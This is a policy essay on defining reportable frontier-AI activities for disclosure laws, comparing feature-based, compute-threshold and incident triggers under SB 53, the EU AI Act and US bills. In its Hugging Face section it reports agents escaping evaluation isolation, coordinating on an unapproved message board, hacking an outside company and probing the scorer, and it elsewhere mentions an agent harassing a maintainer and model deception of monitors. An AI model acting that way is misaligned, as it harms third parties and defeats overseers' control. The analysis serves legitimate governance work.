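# Defining reportable frontier AI activities by structural features rather than outcomes

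## What does a disclosure rule have to define?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems companies build on them. Few companies develop such models, and each knows far more about its own models than outsiders do. A disclosure rule requires the developer to give some of that knowledge to a public authority or to publish it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The United States has no single federal statute for frontier developers, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* points out, though members of Congress have introduced bills.

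The case for these laws starts from a shortage of evidence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should apply its law. Governments may entrench a bad policy if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure eases this dilemma because it produces evidence before legislators commit to anything stricter. The study treats the question of which companies the law should cover as one that California still has to settle, a year after the law passed.

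A disclosure rule has to define who must report, which activity triggers the duty, when the report is due, who receives it and what it contains. Drafters in other fields use much the same list. The OECD's draft disclosure rules for tax schemes cover who has to report, what and when, and add the consequences of non-compliance, according to FM magazine's *OECD releases draft mandatory disclosure rules*.

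California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, has all of these parts. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets them out. The duty applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations of compute. Developers with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year have extra duties. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, the larger developers also send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of models.

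Every other part of a disclosure duty depends on its trigger, which is the subject here. A legislature can shorten the deadline or change the recipient without touching anything else. Lawyers would call the trigger the material scope of the rule. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, separates material scope (what the rule covers) from personal scope (whom), territorial scope (where) and temporal scope (when). Much of the material scope can depend on individual words. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to decide for themselves what "discover" means, since the statute uses the word to start a deadline but doesn't define it, and to work out which of their uses of a model may amount to "deployment".

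### The stages of a model's life

A trigger can apply at any of five stages, and what the developer knows differs at each.

Before a large training run starts, the developer has chosen an architecture, collected data and set a computing budget. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, observe that developers plan training compute carefully, for technical and financial reasons, although the final figure is certain only when the run ends. Much else is also documented by then, and Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that governments receive information on the architecture, compute, data collection, training objectives and training techniques of upcoming runs. The developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do, and Anderljung and colleagues (2023) found no rigorous method for telling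 in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a duty to notify the government at this planning stage, and notes that a frontier run is expensive, lengthy and already subject to internal checks.

Once the first large training run begins, the developer can replace estimates with measurements. It can count the operations used so far and test saved copies of the partly trained model, though those results apply to the copy and not the finished model. California's definition applies from this point, since it covers a person who has only begun to train.

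During post-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change what the model does and how well it does it, so a description filed at the planning stage may no longer fit. Someone other than the original developer may do this work. Anderljung and colleagues raise the case of a model that stays below a compute threshold, is released openly, and crosses the threshold when somebody else trains it further. The finished model's capabilities can be tested only towards the end of this stage.

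Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, which can begin before it offers the model to anyone else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly do this to automate AI research, and that outsiders have little oversight of it. At this stage the company has test results and a record of which teams run the model, on what tasks and with what permissions. The paper sorts the information worth disclosing into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (reported in DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

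No one can observe how customers use a model, or what harm follows, until its public release. Among other duties, the act that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

In practice, these stages can overlap and repeat. A company may use a model internally while post-training continues, and may send a released model back for more training. A rule that ties disclosure to a stage therefore has to specify which changes trigger the duty again. The California and Illinois laws both use the phrase "new or substantially modified", which leaves the developer to judge which changes are substantial.

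### Three kinds of trigger

A hypothetical developer is about to train a new general model and has reserved the chips. It plans to have an existing model write and grade many of the training exercises, and to let the new model design and run experiments inside the company for some months before any customer uses it.

A *feature-based definition* makes an activity reportable if it has one or more listed structural features. A structural feature is a property that someone can check while the activity is planned or under way, without knowing what harm may follow. If the list includes "an AI system will run AI research experiments without a person approving each one", the developer can tell from its own plan whether the activity qualifies and, if so, reports it before the run begins. Tax authorities have long used such lists and call the entries hallmarks.

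A *threshold-based definition* makes an activity reportable once a measured quantity passes a set number. If that quantity is training compute, the developer estimates it and compares the estimate with the figure in the statute. A plan to automate research does not affect whether the activity is reportable.

An *outcome-based definition* makes something reportable because of what happened or could result. If a law requires reports only of incidents, a developer with nothing to file today may have to file a lengthy report eight months later, if its model breaks into another company's servers during an experiment.

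A definition based on features and one based on compute can classify the same training run differently. A modest run to train a model that will have wide permissions inside the company may have a listed feature but fall well below the compute threshold. A very large run for an ordinary chatbot may exceed the threshold without having any of the features.

The distinction between structural features and thresholds is not sharp. Training compute is like a structural feature in its timing, because the developer can estimate it in advance. A threshold differs in the form of its test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value. The report acknowledges that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary because most risks vary continuously, and that thresholds favour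 whatever people can count. Whether an AI system may launch experiments unsupervised is closer to the reason for concern than a count of operations is, but it is much harder to quantify.

Capability tests fall between structural features and outcomes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and from risk thresholds, which concern the likelihood and severity of harm. A model's ability to find software vulnerabilities is a property of the model, not a harm, so developers can test for it before any incident, but only once the model exists. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers can make such a report before releasing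 a model, but not before training it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines a quantity's determination time as the moment it first becomes measurable, and observes that a developer can hardly take special care with its training data if it learns only after deployment that the law covers it. For that reason, Anderljung and colleagues want a definition based on the planned data, algorithms and compute rather than the finished model's performance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* instead defines frontier AI by capability, without fixed figures, and accepts that the boundary shifts with a system's tools, permissions and operating environment. Such a definition is reasonable in a survey of risks, but a company could not use it in March to tell whether a training run starting in April is reportable.

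Capability tests are easier to verify because outsiders with access to the model can repeat them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources, and that the size of a training dataset may be impossible to observe. Many structural features are also hard to verify because they lie in internal plans and access settings. The California report warns, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, very few may conclude that it does.

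### Requirements for a legal definition

Schuett derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US legal principles and from good legislative practice. A definition must not be *over-inclusive*, covering cases outside the rule's purpose, or *under-inclusive*, omitting cases within it. It must be *precise*, so that it is clear whether a case falls under it, and *understandable*, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should be *practicable*, so that applying it takes little effort and only information that is usually available. It should also be *flexible* enough to accommodate technical progress.

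Schuett finds that definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail his most important criteria because the term is too vague and covers too many unlike systems. He then considers three narrower ways to define what a rule covers: technical approaches (how developers make a system), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). All three are precise, understandable and practicable enough, but they can cover too much or too little. A rule for all reinforcement learning, the method of training a system through rewards, would include programs that play board games. A rule for all systems that physically manipulate their surroundings would include vending machines. Definitions based on applications are less over-inclusive, but they still miss cases because much of the risk depends on how the system works. Schuett acknowledges that these judgments are subjective.

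His remedy is to combine elements, as in a rule that covers facial recognition systems based on supervised learning and used by the police. Each condition joined by "and" narrows the rule, which reduces over-inclusiveness but also gives a developer another way to fall outside it. Conditions joined by "or" widen the rule and bring in more harmless cases. A drafter who lists structural features has to decide whether a case must meet any of them or all of them, and that decision affects the scope as much as the features do.

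### Precise rules and open standards

A legislature could also require a report of "any training run that a reasonable developer would regard as posing a serious risk", without listing any features. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) is the classic economic analysis of the choice between a standard like this and a rule. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's content is set afterwards by the court or agency that applies it. Rules typically take more work to write. Standards tend to take more work to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the official judging it later. When people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they plan, they are more likely to follow it. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question, so a list of twenty detailed features is still a rule, though a complex one.

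The trigger of a reporting duty is a strong candidate for a detailed rule, although cost alone seems to favour broader standards for frontier AI. The expense of writing a rule comes once and is recovered through repeated use, but few companies train frontier models and the technology may outdate the rule within a year or two. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mostly with high-level principles for frontier safety and move towards rules as knowledge grows, but adds that the right degree of detail varies from one requirement to another. Detail matters for the trigger because a company that reads a vague one in its own favour may not report at all. A regulator can challenge the quality of a report it has received, but it may never learn that an unreported training run took place.

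A precise definition has the drawback of showing developers where the boundary lies. *Avoidance* means arranging an activity to fall lawfully outside the rule, for example by ending a run just short of the compute figure, or by adding a nominal human approval step so that research no longer counts as unsupervised. *Evasion* means breaking the rule by concealment or false statement, as when a company runs the experiments unsupervised and records approvals that nobody gave. Inspections and penalties work against evasion, but only a better definition helps against avoidance, because the company has broken no rule. An open standard is harder to avoid because no one can be sure of being outside it, but honest developers face the same uncertainty.

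### The cost of a wrong answer

Every definition will make some errors, and how much they matter depends on what the definition triggers. If a ban wrongly covers a harmless training run, society loses the model. If a licensing scheme wrongly covers it, the developer loses months while its chips and staff wait. If a reporting duty wrongly covers it, the developer writes a document and an official reads it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that companies already produce much of the information for internal purposes, which further reduces the work of reporting.

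A reporting duty can justify a wider definition than a licensing requirement because it costs less per activity covered. Let *p* be the share of activities in a class that the authority has good reason to know about, *V* the value of learning of one such activity in time, and *c* the cost that the rule imposes on each activity it covers. Covering the class is worthwhile when *pV* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*V*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *V* is $20 million, a report costs $100,000 to write and read, and a licensing delay costs $10 million. Reporting is then worthwhile if the authority has good reason to know about more than one activity in 200, while licensing requires more than one in two. A licence may prevent more harm than a report, which would raise *V* and narrow the gap, but in this example it costs a hundred times as much.

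Anderljung and colleagues expect any definition of frontier AI to be over-inclusive because model capabilities are so uncertain, and they ask for clear exemptions so that small and academic developers know whether the law covers them. In the inequality, the cost *c* rises with the number of reports because officials' time is limited, and *V* falls towards zero for a report that nobody reads. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns, from experience with incident reporting in other fields, that overly broad criteria can make important reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. The OECD's *Mandatory Disclosure Rules, Action 12* (2015) similarly balances the need for early information against the burden on taxpayers. Leaked reports can also expose trade secrets or details that help attackers, so *c* depends partly on the recipient's security.

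In the United States, the Constitution also limits disclosure rules, because they compel speech. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, courts are more likely to uphold such a rule if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not undue. Requiring a company to report whether a training run has a listed feature fits that description more easily than requiring it to say how dangerous it thinks it is.

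The argument for a broad definition holds only while the rule requires nothing more than reporting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how advance notice of training runs could grow into a mandatory risk assessment, and eventually into a requirement for government approval before a run starts. Each step raises *c*. A legislature that takes those steps and keeps the old trigger would be relying on a definition chosen when mistakes did little harm, even though they would now do much more.

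## What is missed when reporting waits for an incident or a harm?

The simplest rule for a legislature to write requires a developer to report when its model has hurt someone or come close. California and the European Union both chose versions of this rule. Under it, nobody has to decide in advance which training runs are dangerous, but the authority learns about an activity only after something has gone wrong, and sometimes well after.

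### The case against defining by outcome

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (Hernandez, 2025) argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, has to work before the harm occurs. Hernandez, a corporate lawyer who has worked for technology companies, was responding to some campaigners' proposals to ban anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She objects that a category defined only by its final outcome cannot apply until that outcome arrives, and after an extinction nobody is left to enforce the law.

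She wants lawmakers to prohibit precursors instead, as nuclear agreements do with measurable quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. For AI, she suggests the ability to replicate autonomously and the ability to acquire resources at scale, among others, though only as illustrations. She also worries that the penalties would be too weak. Courts can tolerate vague terms in criminal law because society survives a wrong verdict and the prospect of prison discourages people from testing the boundary. But she expects an AGI ban to rely on fines, as the EU AI Act does, and companies could treat those as a cost of doing business.

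The argument treats two definitions as one, though they have different faults. The definition "a system that has caused a catastrophe" applies too late. The definition "a system that could cause a catastrophe" can apply at any time, but nobody can show whether a given system meets it, and a company judging its own model will probably decide that it doesn't.

Lateness is a smaller fault in a reporting rule than in a ban, because a report on a small incident can still help an authority prevent a larger one, while a ban that takes effect after the catastrophe has failed completely. Hernandez's point applies fully only where serious harm arrives without smaller incidents first, or where the developer cannot see them. A duty to report "any model that could cause a catastrophe" would have the same problem of proof as a ban in the same words, since both would depend on the company's own opinion.

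One reader of Hernandez's post on the forum LessWrong doubted that anyone drafts bans this way, since most proposals the reader had heard would limit training compute or the number of advanced chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim was too broad and said she had campaigners' language in mind. Another reader argued that a slogan does not need statutory detail, citing the US federal ban on assault weapons, whose text went well beyond its title. Hernandez thought the example supported her view, because the ban was workable as law only with its list of models and characteristics.

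Another reply used the same statute as a warning. This reader argued that many of the listed features concerned a rifle's military appearance, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The list was precise but did not track the danger. The same objection applies to feature-based reporting, because a developer could comply with a detailed list and the government could still learn nothing useful.

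A lawyer in Tokyo questioned whether precision is necessary. In his experience, Japan's tax authority keeps some boundaries vague and penalises arrangements that defeat the spirit of the law. The authority publishes answers to companies' questions but does not consider itself bound by them when a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernandez doubted this would work in Europe without strict liability, and noted that companies can move work abroad. A vague trigger is also riskier for AI reporting than for tax, because a tax authority already has the company's returns to examine.

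Another reader proposed starting with a definition broader than necessary and narrowing it as knowledge improves, since time is lost waiting for an accurate one. This suits a reporting duty much better than a ban, because mistakes in a reporting duty do little harm.

### What the legal texts count as an incident

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. Article 3(49), as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

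The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" in two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission (2025) left the duty on models out of its draft guidance on Article 73. It published a separate reporting template for model incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

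Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including the theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The reporting duty for models therefore extends beyond the harms listed in Article 3(49).

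AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. Another is loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the statute limits to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

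In California, only the trigger for deception requires no harm, so stealing a copy of a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident if nobody is hurt. The deception trigger applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

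The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, follows California's structure but would drop the injury condition for weight theft and for loss of control. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. It keeps the deception trigger almost unchanged, so three of its four triggers require no harm. The developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The bill doesn't define "loss of control".

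The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another U.S. House of Representatives bill, moves further from outcomes. Its sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Developers would have to report "reportable activity" within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred. The term covers model behaviour, such as evading human oversight or resisting shutdown, and capabilities, including those that could materially help someone carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The requirement would apply only to models that the Secretary of Commerce had designated.

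Two of Moran's clauses are narrower than they look. One requires a developer to report that a model has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, but only if the model did so "when unprompted" and the developer knows or reasonably believes that the implications could be serious. A company that instructs its models to run experiments could argue that all of the work is prompted. The other clause, on near misses, applies when a serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it. If the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, this clause doesn't require a report, and the authority doesn't learn how close those safeguards came to failing.

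### Why incident criteria miss cases

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of such criteria. "Escalation" here means deciding that an incident calls for international coordination, which is a higher bar than a report to a national authority. The researchers started from 27 candidate considerations in AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, settled on eight criteria, and arranged them as a flowchart. They then applied the flowchart to ten incidents, asking whether it would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts to find where the answer changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action.

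The framework worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. It worked less well for harm that builds up across many incidents. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, yet a single image might score only two or three on the study's five-point severity scale. The assessors escalated the case because one criterion allowed them to group incidents with a shared cause.

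Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in the design of existing rules. The one closest to Hernandez's argument is the requirement of confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or find that its weights have been taken, without being able to see what happens next. It therefore cannot tell whether the harm that the law requires has occurred, and the people who could observe that harm don't know where it came from.

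Rules that assess each incident separately can also miss harm that adds up across incidents, as the Grok case illustrates. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. EU rules for banks and other financial firms, by contrast, require them to combine technology failures that share a root cause.

Some conditions are also hard to apply. Before a developer can report an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, it has to work out which obligations are relevant and what in its data would reveal a breach. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they exclude a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

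Finally, reporting that waits for an incident misses harm that has no beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent. There is no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such conditions the way banks monitor fraud losses, with a report due when the rate rises abnormally above a baseline. They acknowledge that nobody yet has the agreed categories or continuous data needed to set that baseline.

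For the most urgent cases, they propose triggers that require an immediate report whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, exfiltration of model weights, and loss of developer control. They cite as precedent the International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. They argue that reporting before harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the hazard and its result.

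The evidence behind these findings is uneven. The study stress-tested its own framework, and its criticisms of the EU and Californian rules rest largely on reading the texts, so it does not measure how many real incidents those laws have missed. The sample of ten cases is small, and the study acknowledges that other assessors might classify some of them differently. The flowchart escalated both the Grok case and the psychological harm case on severity, although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm. On California, the study quotes the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, where property damage can also satisfy the condition on stolen weights. The definition that governs developers' reports requires death or bodily injury, which makes the study's criticism stronger.

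### The attack on Hugging Face

The four texts can be compared on the facts of an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation, a test of its agents' hacking ability, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the events. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

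METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

| Text | Status in July 2026 | Trigger that fits best | Latest first report, counting from July 20 |
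|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Serious cybersecurity breach | July 25 |
| California SB 53 | In force | Deception of the developer | August 4 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 23 | Loss of control | July 23 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, introduced June 25 | Unauthorised access to systems | July 27 |

A duty to report is least certain under California's law. There was no known death or injury and no sign of damage near $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could apply. The secret message board might count as a deceptive technique against OpenAI's monitoring, or merely as unauthorised communication. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply, because the evaluation tested hacking. OpenAI would still have to decide that the agents' conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that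 the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which could support either view. So OpenAI's contestable judgments determined whether it had to report an attack by hundreds of its agents on another company.

In the EU, a break-in at a hosting company might qualify as serious harm to property or as an infringement of data-protection obligations, though neither clearly applies. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits better. But if the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet placed on the EU market, the reporting duty may not have applied.

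Both federal bills would have applied to the case more easily if they had been law. Agents that escape their isolation and attack an outside company are out of their developer's control on any ordinary reading of the FRONTIER Act. Moran's bill expressly covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. OpenAI's lawyers might have invoked that bill's exception for behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it. But the exception also requires that the behaviour not indicate what the model would do in deployment, which is hard to argue after a real break-in.

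All these deadlines start only once the developer knows of something to report. Even under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, the report would have come on July 23, ten days after the attack ended and a week after the victim had gone public. Moran's trigger for cyber capabilities could have required a report before July 11, if OpenAI already knew that its models could help with serious attacks. That report would have described what the models could do, but it need not have mentioned a plan to run 1,200 agents at once.

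OpenAI knew before the evaluation began that the task was hacking and that isolation was supposed to keep the agents away from other people's systems. A feature-based rule covering "autonomous agents with offensive cyber tasks" would have made the evaluation reportable at the planning stage. It would also have covered many harmless evaluations, and an official might have had no reason to single this one out. The reports might have been more useful later, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. An authority with a list of current cyber evaluations could then have asked each developer to check its logs, perhaps shortening the four days it took OpenAI to identify its own agents.

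### What incident triggers do well

Incident triggers can catch failures that no drafter foresaw. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, then publicly targeted the maintainer. A legislature listing dangerous activities in 2024 would probably not have thought of this. Incident reports also show what a list of features should include. Moran's bill allows for such additions by letting the Secretary of Commerce make more capabilities and incidents reportable.

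People outside the company can often see a harm, but they usually can't see structural features. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. A developer that conceals an incident therefore risks having the victim report it.

Severe incidents are also rare, so a trigger based on them produces few reports, and officials can read each one closely. But a low count is hard to interpret. If California receives no reports in a year, the models may be safe, the conditions for reporting may be too strict, or developers may not be looking for incidents. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, which gives a company some reason not to search its logs. The federal bills use a reasonable-belief standard, so a company that ignored relevant facts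 it had would find it harder to claim it didn't know. Moran's bill also lowers the legal risk of reporting candidly by barring the use of a report in court or enforcement proceedings against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself.

### Loss of control without harm

An incident trigger begins to resemble a structural feature once a legislature removes the condition of harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would check whether it still controlled its own model, and would not need to know whether an escaped agent had injured anyone or damaged anything. Unlike a structural feature, however, this trigger applies only after control has been lost, so the developer could not report on the basis of a plan.

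The phrase needs a definition before anyone can apply it consistently. On a broad reading, an agent that gets past a filter and opens one forbidden web page is out of control, and a large developer might have such cases every week. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control only when it tries to stop a model and fails. OpenAI might then argue that it never lost control, because it moved to contain the agents once it knew what they were doing.

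A drafter could define reportable activity by conditions that a company can check, such as an agent acting outside the environment the developer authorised or using credentials nobody gave it. Both conditions describe how a system is operating, without referring to harm. The rule could also apply earlier, when an agent has a network route that would let it leave its environment. The developer could check for that before the experiment starts, but the number of reports would rise sharply because many agents need network access to do ordinary work.

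## How well do compute thresholds pick out the training runs that matter?

A legislature that wants reports before anything goes wrong needs a test that a company can apply to its plans. Lawmakers have most often chosen training compute, which a company can estimate with a few multiplications and without judging how dangerous the model will be. How well the test works depends on which computation the law counts and how closely compute still correlates with what models can do.

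### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

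C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that process each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation that allowed for the very long texts in part of the training gave 4.06 × 10^25.

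Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold that American states use. A second model, with 49 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, needs about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The second model might store a trillion parameters, as many as the first, and still need less than a tenth of the compute.

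A developer can also estimate a run's compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. That share is typically between 20% and 60%. Training the first model on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, would take about 69 days. The developer can tell from those figures that the run will cross both thresholds.

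Thresholds are harder to apply to models that fall close to them. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size wouldn't change the first model's position under EU law, since it exceeds the threshold twelvefold, but it could change the second's, which is only 12% below. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 8.8 × 10^24 could meet that standard even if the true total were 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

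### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Effect of crossing it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, notice to the Commission | Duties have applied since August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Model falls within the act | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
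| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Model falls within the act | Signed in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal of September 2024 | 10^26 | Quarterly reports on planned runs | Never adopted |

The EU threshold creates a presumption, which a provider can rebut by arguing that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that category. California's threshold is part of a definition, so neither developers nor the state can make such exceptions. This gives developers certainty, but the state cannot extend the definition to a worrying model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

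The EU rule can also produce a report before training starts. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Erben and colleagues estimate, from limited public information, that developers typically know a model will meet the threshold a few weeks before the main run begins. They recommend one notice when the developer commits its computing resources, another when training ends and a third when the model is final. They concede that the first notice has limited value for assessing risk because there is no trained model yet.

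The EU also has a lower threshold. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier working paper had suggested 10^22, according to the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The tenfold increase between draft and final text suggests that setting this apparently technical number involves a lot of judgment.

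The United States had a federal compute threshold for about fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about current or planned training above 10^26 operations. Companies also had to describe how they protected model weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models that use biological sequence data (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*, 2024).

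In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports under the order. Companies would have disclosed any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, along with any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The proposal remains the closest American precedent for reporting planned training runs, since SB 53 does not require developers to announce runs in advance.

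### What goes into the total

The formula covers one run on one body of data. A company may also generate training text with a second model, train several versions that it abandons, and run reinforcement learning for weeks after the main run. If a law refers only to "training compute," it is unclear how much of this additional compute counts.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the first large training run. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that a developer cannot sensibly recount compute for every fine-tuned version. The second reason is now weaker. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, which includes fine-tuning, and they admit that they would not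 have foreseen this a year earlier.

Three other proposals differ from this and from one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, favours a fairly narrow count in its 2024 *Issue Brief*. Erben and colleagues would count whatever directly changes the final model's parameters, and work that depends on the model's current state. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count all the compute the developer uses on the project, with exceptions. The Commission's guidelines fall between these positions.

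| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training of the final model | No separate rule | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | No separate rule | Leave out if other models could reuse it | Count, including rejected samples | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No separate rule | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless it was already openly available |
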